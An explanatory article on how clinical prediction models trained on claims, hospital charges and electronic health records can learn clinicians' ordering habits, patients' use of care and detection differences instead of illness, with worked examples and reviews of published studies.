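# Proxy and confounding risks in machine-learning models trained on administrative health data

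## What do administrative health data record, and what can a model learn from them?

Administrative health data are the records that hospitals, clinics, pharmacies and insurers make to run, bill for or monitor health services. They include insurance claims, hospital charges, discharge codes and dispensed prescriptions. These records already exist and often cover whole populations for many years, so researchers, insurers and health ministries train machine-learning models on them to predict who will fall ill, enter hospital or die. But the records show illness only through the care people receive. A model can therefore predict well by picking up who sought help, what a doctor suspected or how a clinic fills in its forms. Such a model may fail in places or for purposes where these patterns no longer track illness.

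### The main kinds of record

*Real-World Data* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for drug companies, defines claims as the information sent to insurers to obtain payment for treatments and other interventions. Researchers make heavy use of claims from Medicare, a US federal insurance programme. ResDAC's *Strengths and Limitations of CMS Administrative Data in Research* (2021), a guide from a centre that helps researchers use these files, reports that over 98% of US adults aged 65 and over are enrolled. The files include diagnoses, procedures and dates of admission and discharge, but not blood pressure, pulse or the results of common tests. A lung cancer code does not include the stage of the cancer, and a drug record does not include a diagnosis, so an analyst often has to guess why the doctor prescribed the drug. ResDAC's rule of thumb is that a field that affects payment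 will be more reliable than one that does not.

Hospital charges are the itemised lines of a hospital's bill, such as nights in a bed, scans and drugs. A discharge abstract summarises one hospital stay, with codes for the diagnoses and procedures. In *Secondary use of routinely collected administrative health data for epidemiologic research*, Emerson, McLinden and colleagues draw on long experience with British Columbia's files. They write that Canada's discharge database captures virtually all acute hospital stays in most regions. They also warn that it records a transfer between two hospitals as two stays, which a careless analyst will count as a readmission.

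Dispensing registers list the drugs that pharmacies supplied. For outpatients, a dispensing record usually shows more reliably than a prescription that the patient obtained the drug, but it cannot confirm that the patient took it. Registers built from insurance claims also miss free samples and many drugs that patients pay for themselves.

An electronic health record is a care provider's own record of a patient. It holds notes, vital signs, test results, orders and codes. Hospitals also use it to produce bills, so the same diagnosis code may appear in both the patient's record and a claim. The record also includes a problem list, which is meant to show the patient's current conditions, but entries can stay on it long after a problem has gone. Claims cover a patient's care across providers for as long as she keeps the same insurer, while an electronic health record usually covers only care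 within one provider's network.

### From symptom to stored row

The biomedical informatics researchers George Hripcsak and David Albers proposed the *healthcare process model*. As Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) summarise it in *Biases in electronic health record data*, an analyst must treat the record as an indirect measure of the patient's true state, because a recording process stands between the two. For example, a patient might be a 58-year-old woman who has undiagnosed type 2 diabetes and feels thirsty and tired.

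Her diabetes is not yet recorded anywhere. A disease must be diagnosed before it can appear in the files, and ResDAC names diabetes, hypertension and depression as diseases that often go undiagnosed. Whether she sees a doctor depends on how bad she feels, but also on her insurance, the distance to the clinic and whether she can take a morning off work. These things differ between groups. Poorer people and some immigrant groups may be less likely to seek care for mental health and substance use (Emerson and colleagues). If she pays for a private clinic herself, there may be no claim.

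Even when a patient sees a doctor, her blood sugar goes unmeasured unless the doctor suspects something and orders a test. Money and guidelines affect testing as much as suspicion does. *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (Verheij, Curcin and colleagues, 2018) compares blood pressure readings in British and Dutch general practice. The British payment scheme encouraged a yearly reading for the whole population, while the Dutch scheme rewarded readings only for patients with certain chronic diseases, such as diabetes. Anyone who compares average readings between the two countries is therefore comparing the general public with the chronically ill, even if every doctor recorded every reading perfectly. A missing result is just as hard to interpret. The FDA lists four explanations: the doctor never ordered the test, the doctor ordered it but nobody did it,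 the laboratory did it but the result never reached the database, or the result got lost when someone prepared the data. An analyst who sees only a blank can't tell which of these happened. When a doctor does order a test, the order and even its time of day can indicate how worried the doctor was.

When a doctor enters a diabetes code after a high test result, the code carries the date of the diagnosis, as Agniel and colleagues point out, and the disease may have begun years earlier. The choice of code depends on the software, the coding system and the payment rules. One coding system for general practice has only about 600 codes for diagnoses and symptoms, far fewer than the systems that hospitals use. Payment rules can lead doctors to record "low mood" instead of "depression", an example given by Verheij and colleagues. They also suggest that doctors may hesitate to record an uncertain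 diagnosis when colleagues will see it.

Next the doctor prescribes metformin, a common diabetes drug. Outpatient data generally record that the doctor wrote the prescription and the patient collected the tablets, but not whether she swallowed them. If the doctor later changes her dose by phone without writing a new prescription, the claims will not show the change.

Two years later she spends a week in hospital with an infected foot. In the United States a professional coder reads the chart after she leaves and assigns codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Software uses the codes to place the stay in a payment group, and codes for serious additional conditions can justify a higher one, as *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* describes. So the hospital has a financial reason to look for such conditions. Albu, Gao and colleagues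 (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, add that hospital diagnosis codes typically don't record when the event happened and sometimes name a condition that the doctors only considered. In emergency departments clinicians may choose the codes themselves, in a hurry. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a study of four departments in Tasmania, raters judged 66.8% of such codes accurate and 4.3% incorrect, and the results differed markedly between hospitals. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, so their ratings are also uncertain.

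Billing records can omit visits or make diagnoses ambiguous. In British Columbia, doctors paid per visit bill for each one, but visits to doctors paid a salary or a fixed sum per patient may never reach the main billing file. The province's common datasets drop decimal points from ICD codes, and billing systems sometimes add a leading zero, so diabetes (250) could be mistaken for melioidosis (0250), a bacterial infection.

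Verheij and colleagues list 13 possible sources of bias along this route, drawn from experience and discussion, and concede that very little is known about their size or direction. Mikkelsen (2026) measured one narrow case in *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*, using electronic health records from 60 US hospitals to count the heart rates that nurses charted in a patient's first 24 hours of intensive care. Differences between hospitals accounted for about 35% of the variation in that count, and differences between units within a hospital for about 4%. Mikkelsen warns against attributing the hospital share to charting habits alone, since some hospitals may have sent incomplete data and patients may differ between hospitals.

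### Training a model and scoring it

In supervised prediction, a developer starts with many past cases. Each case has inputs, such as age, diagnosis codes and drugs up to a certain date, and a label, the recorded outcome to predict, such as a hospital admission in the following year. An algorithm uses some of the cases, the training set, to fit a rule that turns inputs into a predicted risk. The developer then applies the rule to a separate set of cases, the test set, and compares the predicted risks with the recorded outcomes.

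Harish, Ravaut and colleagues, in *Developing Machine Learning Algorithms on Routinely Collected Administrative Health Data*, describe four models of this kind for Ontario, Canada. The models predict four outcomes between 30 days and three years ahead: new diabetes, diabetes complications, hospital stays that good outpatient care might have prevented, and hospital stays for Covid-19. They scored between 0.77 and 0.85 on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

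An invented example shows how the usual measures are related. A model sorts 1,000 patients into two groups and predicts the same risk for everyone within a group.

| | Had the outcome | Did not | Total | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 | 2.2% |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 30 of 50, or 60%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who had the outcome, here 30 of 100, or 30%. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. It is perfect in this table because the predicted risks match the observed rates of 30% in the flagged group and 2.2% in the rest. AUROC compares each of the 50 patients who had the outcome with each of the 950 who did not, for a total of 47,500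 pairs. The model ranks 30 × 880 = 26,400 pairs correctly and ties on 19,700, which count as half, so AUROC is (26,400 + 9,850) / 47,500, or 0.76.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. But the flagged patients would then have a predicted risk of 0.3%, which few doctors would act on. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had the outcome, and the model flagged the same share of them and the same share of patients without it, it would flag 6 patients correctly and about 73 wrongly. The positive predictive value would fall from 30% to about 8%. Van Calster and colleagues conclude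 that no value of AUROC is high enough by itself to call a model useful.

### What an input can stand for

Many inputs in administrative data are *care-process variables*, which record what the health system did (a visit, an order, a prescription), so the patient's physical state has to be inferred. These inputs are often *proxy predictors*, which predict because they stand in for something unmeasured. For example, a metformin prescription can stand in for high blood sugar in a claims file that has no test results. Proxies can also come from outside the care process, such as the FDA's example of a mother's education standing in for social and economic status in studies of child health.

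The label can also be a proxy. A *proxy label* is a recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict in place of the outcome that matters. For example, a model trained on depression codes predicts who will be diagnosed with depression, but many people with depression are never diagnosed. The cost of a patient's care is another proxy label when it is used in place of how ill the patient is.

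A *confounder* influences both a predictor and the outcome and so creates or distorts the association between them. Smoking leads to prescriptions for nicotine patches and also causes lung cancer, so patches will predict lung cancer in almost any pharmacy file. A *spurious predictor* is an input whose link with the outcome holds in the training records but fails under the conditions in which the model will be used. Emerson and colleagues report that rural hospitals in Alberta used the code for an unspecified stroke more often than urban ones. A model trained there might treat the code as a sign of rural care, and it would then make errors in a region where urban hospitals use the code just as often.

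*Leakage* occurs when a model is trained or tested using information that would not be available when the prediction is made, or that restates the outcome being predicted. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model for heart patients, where the developers select those patients by their discharge codes. The hospital wants a prediction on the day of admission, before those codes exist.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. British Columbia's hospitals moved to a new version of the ICD in April 2001, and recorded secondary diagnoses appeared to rise. The rise was probably an artefact of the change, but a model trained on the older records would have been applied to a population that looked sicker.

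### Why a test on the same records misses the problem

Developers commonly create the test set by splitting one body of records at random. This guards against the risk that the model has memorised chance features of the training cases, but not against a pattern that runs through all the records.

In a hypothetical region, doctors book home visits by a nurse only for patients who seem frail. Of the patients with a home visit on record, 20% enter hospital within six months, against 4% of the others. If the records are split at random, both halves will have roughly these rates, so a model that learns from one half that a home visit means high risk will score well on the other. In a region that offers a home visit to everyone over 75, however, a visit does not indicate that a doctor thought the patient frail, and the model will rate many healthy people as high risk. Testing on the second half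 of the original records could not reveal this problem, because the same doctors' habit produced both halves. A larger dataset from the same region would only make the estimates of 20% and 4% more precise.

Van Calster and colleagues call testing a model on people from the same population as its training data *internal validation*, and testing it on people from another place, period or setting *external validation*. External validation in a new place can expose the home-visit problem only if practice differs there. Two regions with the same payment rules may well share the practice that causes the problem, in which case the model would pass in both.

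### One predictor, different uses

A predictor can be useful without causing the outcome. A high white blood cell count does not cause a bacterial infection, but doctors are right to pay attention to it. Agniel and colleagues similarly argue that traces of the care process carry information and that analysts should not dismiss them as noise. However, a non-causal predictor can be sound for one decision and misleading for another, even when the model and its accuracy stay the same.

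The Ontario models used people's past contact with the health system, among other inputs. This is easy to defend for planning, because contact with care is part of what a planner wants to forecast. The 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk of diabetes complications accounted for over $400 million in costs, which is useful to know when setting a budget. But if a clinic used a model that relies on past contact to find people with undiagnosed diabetes, a woman who had symptoms but had not yet seen a doctor about them would rank near the bottom of the list because she had few records. A doctor could also do serious harm by stopping a patient's insulin because insulin prescriptions raise the predicted risk. The prescription is a sign that the patient's diabetes is hard to control, and the insulin helps keep the patient alive.

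## How much of a model's accuracy comes from what clinicians already did?

A test order is a clue to how worried the doctor was, and a model can use it without any measurement of the patient's body. Agniel and colleagues assessed how strong this clue is in electronic health records by comparing the timing of laboratory tests with their results. Three years later, two of these researchers and others compared models trained on hospital charges with models trained on full patient records.

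### The timing of a test against its result

Agniel and colleagues studied 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and checked whether the records showed them alive in July 2009. They first looked only at whether each patient had a given laboratory test on record, ignoring the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having a test ordered was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 kinds of test studied. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

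The researchers then picked one test of each kind at random for each patient, along with the previous test of that kind if there was one. Some models used the results, and others used the hour of the day, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. Timing or results improved on age, sex and race for 174 tests, and timing did better than results for 118 of them (68%). When the researchers predicted readmission within 30 days instead, timing did better than results for 56 of 70 tests.

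Their worked example is the white blood cell count, which can be abnormal in infections, leukaemia and many other conditions.

| White cell count | When the doctor ordered it | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% |
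| Abnormally high | At least a year after the last count | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal count at 4 pm, because doctors generally see only sick people in the middle of the night. Many of the early-morning tests came from patients already in hospital, but this explained only part of the pattern. Some of the rest may be biological, since certain laboratory values vary over the day.

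Much of timing's advantage over results came from the gap between tests. When the researchers used a single test per patient, which left no gap to measure, some form of the result was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day was the best for 118. Results also predicted better than timing for several tests that track failing organs closely, such as troponin, lactate and arterial oxygen. Each model deliberately used only one kind of test and left out diagnoses, drugs and smoking, so we can't tell from the study what share of a full model's accuracy comes from timing.

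### Predicting from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) addressed that question more directly in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They call data *clinician-initiated* if they exist because a clinician made a decision, such as a non-routine test order, a prescription, a diagnosis or a referral. Direct measurements of the patient, and orders that every similar patient gets, are *non-clinician-initiated*. A single blood test can supply both kinds of data, because the decision to order it is clinician-initiated but the result is not.

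The group used administrative data on 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their fullest models used demographics, admission details (such as whether the admission was an emergency) and all charges from the first calendar day. One heart-attack patient's first-day charges listed an electrocardiogram, two troponin tests, a chest X-ray, aspirin, heparin and a bed with heart monitoring, but no test results. The researchers treated charges as clinician-initiated data, although bills also include routine orders.

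For comparison, they took published figures from *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018). That team, from Google and three universities, trained its models on the full records of 216,221 admissions at two academic hospitals, including notes, vital signs and test results.

| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
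|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charges models came this close with far less data. *Behind the paper*, the group's account of the work, gives an average of about 120 items per admission, compared with 217,000 in the full records. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the loss of accuracy modest, but it seems larger than that for deaths. An AUROC of 0.89 means that, in 11% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranked the two wrongly, more than twice the 5% for the full-record model.

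Several other differences between the studies put the charges models at a disadvantage. The full-record models had 24 hours of data, while the charges models had only 30 minutes of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm. The charges had no reliable order within the day and were not linked to the same patient's earlier admissions. One charges model per outcome covered all 973 hospitals, whereas Rajkomar and colleagues at Google tuned their models to each of their two hospitals. The readmission scores were also measured at different times. Rajkomar and colleagues reached 0.77 at discharge, but 24 hours after admission their models scored only 0.74 and 0.73 at the two hospitals, not far above the charges model's 0.71.

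The result is also harder to interpret in either direction because the patients and hospitals differed, and AUROC depends partly on how varied the patients are. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that demographics and admission details alone captured most of the signal, so not all of the charges models' accuracy came from first-day orders.

Similar scores also don't prove that two models rely on the same information. A patient in shock has low blood pressure and gets many urgent orders, so a model could rank her as high risk from either. The full-record models had access to both. Rajkomar and colleagues show which parts of the record their model gave weight to for one woman with advanced breast cancer, who died ten days after admission. These included the antibiotics she received, notes about infected fluid around her lungs, a nurse's rating of her risk of pressure sores and the brand name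 of a chest tube. An older score for the same patient relied mostly on her pulse and blood results. This is one patient, but it fits the suspicion that full-record models also rely heavily on what staff did and wrote.

### The heart-attack test

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also trained one model on all admissions and another only on patients with heart attacks, then tested both on heart-attack admissions from 2018. The specialised model did better, despite training on far fewer patients.

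Their explanation is that an order means different things in different settings. Among all patients in a hospital, a troponin test suggests that someone suspects a heart attack. Among patients who have had one, nearly everybody gets the test, so it is not very informative, and a departure from the usual treatment may be more so. A model trained on all patients has to infer what the doctor suspected, whereas a model trained only on heart attack patients is used where the diagnosis is already known.

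The result fits this account but doesn't establish it. Blood pressure and kidney function may also predict death differently after a heart attack, so a model built purely on measurements might gain from specialisation too. The researchers did not train one for comparison. They also chose the patients by payment group, which a hospital assigns after discharge. To use the specialised model, a hospital would have to recognise those patients on the first day, which the researchers name as a key challenge.

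### How an order carries a suspicion

A doctor's view of what might be wrong with a patient often goes unrecorded, but acting on it leaves an order or a charge in the data. A model that links that order or charge to the outcome has therefore learned something about the doctor's judgement. *Behind the paper* notes, for example, that doctors tend to order a troponin test when they already suspect a heart attack, so a model that relies on the order can be highly accurate without giving them new information.

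*Prediction of postoperative infections by strategic data imputation and explainable machine learning* (2025) gives figures for another test, C-reactive protein, which is a blood marker of inflammation. Seven days after surgery, the odds that a doctor had ordered this test were about six times as high for patients who developed an infection as for those who did not. Doctors may have ordered some of these tests after diagnosing an infection rather than because they suspected one, but either way a model could predict infection from the order without the result.

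The problem is clearest when the doctor's suspicion is wrong. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but a model that relies on the order still rates the patient as high risk. Invented figures for 1,000 patients with chest pain illustrate how large the error can be.

| | Heart attack | No heart attack | Actual risk | Risk predicted from the order alone |
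|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ordered, abnormal result | 38 | 8 | 83% | 20% |
| Test ordered, normal result | 2 | 152 | 1.3% | 20% |
| No test ordered | 4 | 796 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Doctors ordered the test for 200 patients, and 40 of them had a heart attack, so the model predicts a 20% risk for all 200. It does well by the usual measures, with an AUROC of 0.87 and perfect calibration. But the model doesn't use the test result, which the doctor already has. For the 154 patients whose result was normal, its prediction is about 15 times too high.

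The score will probably stay wrong until the doctor's next steps, such as sending the patient home, enter the record. Until then, a doctor who mistakes the score for an independent warning may order more tests to find out what she has missed, and those orders may raise the score further. The training records contain no patients whose doctors ordered tests because of the model, so its predictions are now based on a pattern of care that was absent from its training data. Sepsis models that use treatment orders as inputs can create the same feedback loop.

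Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should first outperform predictions based on clinicians' behaviour alone, and they offer their charges models as that baseline. This standard is demanding, but a model could meet it by using more detailed traces of the same behaviour, such as nurses' notes. A more direct check is to score only the predictions made before clinicians showed any suspicion.

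They also propose comparing predictions from the two kinds of data. One model could estimate a patient's risk from what the doctor did after a lung scan, and another from the scan itself. If the first gave a low risk and the second a high one, either the image model had misread the scan or the doctor had missed a clot, and someone should check the scan again.

### Informative presence

Agniel and colleagues want to keep such signals because an order at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which the record doesn't otherwise capture. For 127 of the 210 tests in their data, models that used both timing and results outperformed models that used only one. They suggest that researchers who have only claims data could look for tests repeated at short intervals to guess which results were abnormal. Insurers could use such patterns to forecast costs,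 and hospital managers could use them to find clinics that order tests unusually.

In *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020) define *informative presence* as the case where the presence or absence of a patient's data gives information about her health. In *informative observation*, the timing or frequency of her measurements gives that information. They distinguish this from ordinary missing data, which someone meant to collect, because a doctor who sees no reason to measure a healthy patient's blood pressure never intended to record it.

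Sisk and colleagues found 36 articles with methods for using such information in prediction. The commonest approach, in 24 of them, is to add a variable that describes the measuring. Suppose a model predicts death in intensive care from bilirubin, a marker of liver function, and blood pressure. Everyone has a blood pressure reading, but only some patients have a bilirubin test. The model can then take the form

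logit P(death) = β₀ + β₁ × bilirubin + β₂ × blood pressure + γR

where R is 1 if someone measured bilirubin and 0 if nobody did. For patients without the test, the developer fills in a plausible value. The coefficient γ is the weight that the model gives to the decision to test. If γ is 0.7, a tested patient has about twice the predicted odds of death of an untested patient with the same blood pressure and the same bilirubin value, measured or filled in. A developer can also replace R with a count of the tests in the first 24 hours.

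Another method is to fit a separate model for each pattern of available tests. This avoids filling in missing values, but the number of models soon becomes unmanageable, since ten optional tests allow 1,024 patterns. The most elaborate methods treat the patient's true condition as a hidden state and infer it partly from how often staff take measurements. They can track a sudden increase in monitoring that a simple count would obscure, but they need much more computation.

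Sisk and colleagues see informative presence as an opportunity for prediction, but warn that a missing test may mean different things in different hospitals because they monitor patients differently. Its meaning can also change within a hospital once a model goes into use, because staff start to measure the model's inputs. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) illustrates this problem with synthetic data. If doctors once skipped a test only when they saw no need for it, but now order it for everyone, a missing result no longer indicates a healthy patient.

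In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) measured how much doctors' test orders add to a model's accuracy, using electronic health records from 6,039 stays on general wards at a South Korean hospital. Lactate results were missing for over 80% of patients who stayed stable but only 7% of those who later died, had a cardiac arrest or needed unplanned intensive care. A model using vital signs and age had an AUROC of 0.831. Adding whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, without the results, raised it to 0.849.

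Sim and colleagues also tested a commercial warning score that replaces most missing values with normal ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.883 when they instead used values typical of patients who had the test. The researchers, several of whom work for the company that makes the score, think this change removed the information in which values were missing. They may be right, but the score was built to expect normal values there, so any other replacement might also have lowered its AUROC.

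The signal looks weaker in intensive care. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted death within the next 12 hours for 23,426 patients in one Boston hospital's intensive care units. A model using only how often staff took measurements and how many hours lacked one had an AUROC of 0.76. Clinical values alone gave 0.85 and the two together 0.86, so the pattern of measurement added almost nothing. One likely reason is that staff watch every patient closely in intensive care, so how often they measure a patient depends less on how worried they are.

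Shi and colleagues also found that how often patients were measured varied with race, even after adjusting for severity of illness and other differences. White patients averaged 30.6 oxygen readings in the first 24 hours and Black patients averaged 28.8. A model that assigns higher risk to patients who are measured more often could therefore underestimate the risk of patients whom staff check less often.

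### Newer and larger models

The models in the two original studies are old by the standards of machine learning, and newer ones might get more information from the measurements themselves. Some recent experiments test this by deleting every numerical value from the records while keeping the events. The records then show that a patient had a potassium test, but not the result.

Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026), in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, converted hospital records to plain text and used them to further train a language model already trained on general text. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, trained smaller models from scratch, and in one version removed the values and times of events. Both studies used MIMIC-IV, a public set of electronic health records from Beth Israel Deaconess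 Medical Center in Boston.

| Outcome | Gupta and colleagues: events only | Full data | Al Attrach and colleagues: events only | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.802 | 0.823 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.851 | 0.887 | 0.762 | 0.785 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.752 | 0.775 | 0.688 | 0.699 |

The two groups set up their predictions differently, so their figures are comparable only within each study. In both studies, the models kept most of their accuracy without any test results. Values mattered more for predicting death than for predicting readmission, where Al Attrach and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy from removing values alone. Gupta and colleagues also trained a much simpler model that only counted how often each code appeared in a patient's history. That model reached 0.868 for death in hospital and 0.742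 for readmission.

Neither group lost much accuracy by removing the time between events. This seems to conflict with the Boston laboratory study, but both groups kept the events in order, so a burst of repeated tests would still appear as a run of similar entries.

*Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger collection, the records of about 2.6 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre. Models were trained on these records to predict 26 types of cancer. The main version used demographics, diagnoses, drugs and procedures. Versions that also included laboratory measurements and other observations did only marginally better.

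These experiments set an upper limit on how much of a model's accuracy comes from clinicians' suspicions. The true share is probably well below that limit, because the events left after removing the numeric values include diagnoses, and a code for metastatic cancer reflects the patient's disease as well as a doctor's decision to record it. The evidence also comes from few hospitals. Gupta, Al Attrach and Shi all used data from the same Boston hospital, and Agniel's two hospitals are also in Boston.

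### Using clinicians' concern on purpose

A model that only repeats what a clinician already thinks may still be useful to somebody else. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, and they respond by checking more often and writing more comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (2021) notes that other staff rarely look at these comments. It describes CONCERN, a warning system that turns patterns of checking and commenting in the electronic health record into a risk score for the whole care team.

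A randomised trial covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions compared units that used CONCERN with units that gave usual care. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients in the CONCERN units died in hospital, against 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely with CONCERN, according to *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, a page from Columbia DBMI, the department that developed the system. The increase may mean that doctors acted sooner on the nurses' worries.

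The trial is the best evidence that a model built on clinicians' behaviour can help patients. It compared the system with usual care, so it did not test whether nurses' behaviour works better than vital signs as an input. Sarah Rossetti, the trial's first author, says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' decisions and expertise. If a hospital told nurses to check patients less often whenever the score was low, a nurse's growing worry would be less likely to show up in the record, and the score could stay low while the patient got worse.

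## How does contact with the health system come to look like illness?

Contact with the health system affects both a model's inputs and the outcomes it learns to predict. As the example of the woman with diabetes showed, a disease has to be noticed, tested for and diagnosed before it enters the records, and many people don't complete these steps. About 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed, according to figures cited in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026).

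Someone who sees doctors often has more chances to be diagnosed, so her records make her look sicker than an equally ill person who rarely goes. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) cites a study by John Wennberg and others, which used insurance claims and found that patients' scores on the Charlson index were associated with how often they saw a doctor. The index is a common measure of illness that adds points for each serious diagnosis on record. Part of this association reflects real illness, because ill people need more visits, but a score built from diagnoses can't show how much.

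### Predicting strokes from sinusitis

The best-known demonstration is *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) used a hospital's electronic health records to predict which emergency patients would soon have a stroke. Two of the six strongest predictors, an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, are well-established risk factors. The other four were an accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, colon cancer screening and acute sinusitis.

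When a model uses records of colon cancer screening, a blocked nose or a lump to predict stroke, those records reflect a person's habits as a patient more than the causes of stroke. They show that she sees a doctor about symptoms and accepts invitations to screening. The same habits affect whether a stroke is recorded. A mild stroke may cause only some numbness or slurred speech. One person goes straight to the emergency department, where a doctor suspects a stroke and orders a scan, while another goes to bed and feels better in the morning. Only the first has a stroke on record, so the model predicts a mixture of having a stroke and getting it diagnosed.

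The use of care is a confounder because it influences both the predictor (sinusitis on record) and the outcome (a stroke on record). Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data are unusual because neither the inputs nor the outcomes are measured perfectly. Random errors in inputs and outcomes would mostly weaken a model. But when the use of care causes errors in both, it can create an association between unrelated conditions.

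The exercise is an illustration and doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy came from patients' use of care. Some of the odd predictors may also reflect biology a little. An injury may result from a fall, which can be a sign of frailty, and colon cancer screening suggests that a patient is middle-aged or older.

The paper's title names two things that a model might automate, moral hazard and error. Moral hazard is economists' term for people using more of something because an insurer pays for it. If a hospital used the stroke model to choose patients for extra preventive care, it would tend to choose people who already use a lot of care, perhaps more than they need, and pass over people who rarely come in. If doctors regularly miss strokes in some kinds of patient, the model will underestimate those patients' risk, and a doctor who trusts it will keep missing their strokes.

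Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) later studied doctors' errors in testing for heart attacks in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They predicted each emergency patient's risk and compared it with the doctor's decision to test. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low and left many high-risk patients untested, some of whom later had serious complications or died. In slides on the same work, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) reports that up to 90% of such tests in emergency departments are wasted, while missed heart attacks remain the top malpractice claim.

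The researchers offer some evidence that doctors give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If so, a label taken from test results would miss many heart attacks without chest pain, and a model trained on that label would probably overrate chest pain too.

### Two groups with the same disease

An invented example shows how the error gets into a model and why the usual tests don't find it. Two groups of 1,000 people have the same rate of a disease, but doctors detect 80% of cases in group A and 40% in group B.

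| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 80 | 40 |
| Recorded rate | 8% | 4% |
| Ill but undiagnosed | 20 | 60 |
| Share ill among people without a diagnosis | 2.2% | 6.3% |

If doctors never diagnose the disease in healthy people, then

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases detected

which gives 10% × 80% = 8% for group A and 10% × 40% = 4% for group B. The training data contain only the left-hand side of this equation. A model that fits them perfectly predicts a risk of 8% for people in group A and 4% for people in group B, although the true risk is 10% in both.

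The developer then checks the model on a test set from the same records. The recorded rates there are again 8% and 4%, so calibration looks perfect. The AUROC is 0.59, which is modest but better than chance. If it were measured against true illness, it would be exactly 0.5, because the two groups are equally ill. The model scores above chance only because doctors find the disease more often in one group.

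Like the Ontario models, this model could be useful for planning as long as detection stays the same, but it would misdirect a search for missed cases. If a health service started with the undiagnosed people at highest predicted risk, it would start with group A, even though an undiagnosed person in group B is nearly three times as likely to be ill.

The example assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. If it couldn't, it would predict 6% for everyone, which is equally too low for both groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers took several collections of medical images and relabelled 25% of the diseased cases in one group as healthy. They trained models on the altered labels and tested them on the correct ones. Where it was hard to tell from an image which group a patient belonged to, accuracy did not fall significantly,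 because the models could learn what the disease looks like from the other group. The easier it was to tell, the worse the models did for the group with the false labels.

Administrative data are likely to resemble the second case. Even if a developer leaves out race, income and insurance, the number of visits and the kinds of clinic in a patient's record will often show how closely doctors monitor that patient.

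### When an untested patient counts as healthy

Developers often build this error into the label by taking the outcome from a test result and marking everyone without a test as free of the disease. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* why this is common. A model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else, and tested patients may be a small minority. For some conditions, including sepsis, the usual definitions rely on test results, so an untested patient counts as negative.

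Let y be 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if a clinician tested for it and 0 if not. With a perfectly accurate test, the recorded label is

ỹ = t × y

An ill patient without a test therefore gets the same label, 0, as a healthy one. Chang and colleagues use the term *disparate censorship* when the share of patients tested differs between groups, and *undertesting* when one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. The distinction matters because a group with less disease may reasonably get fewer tests.

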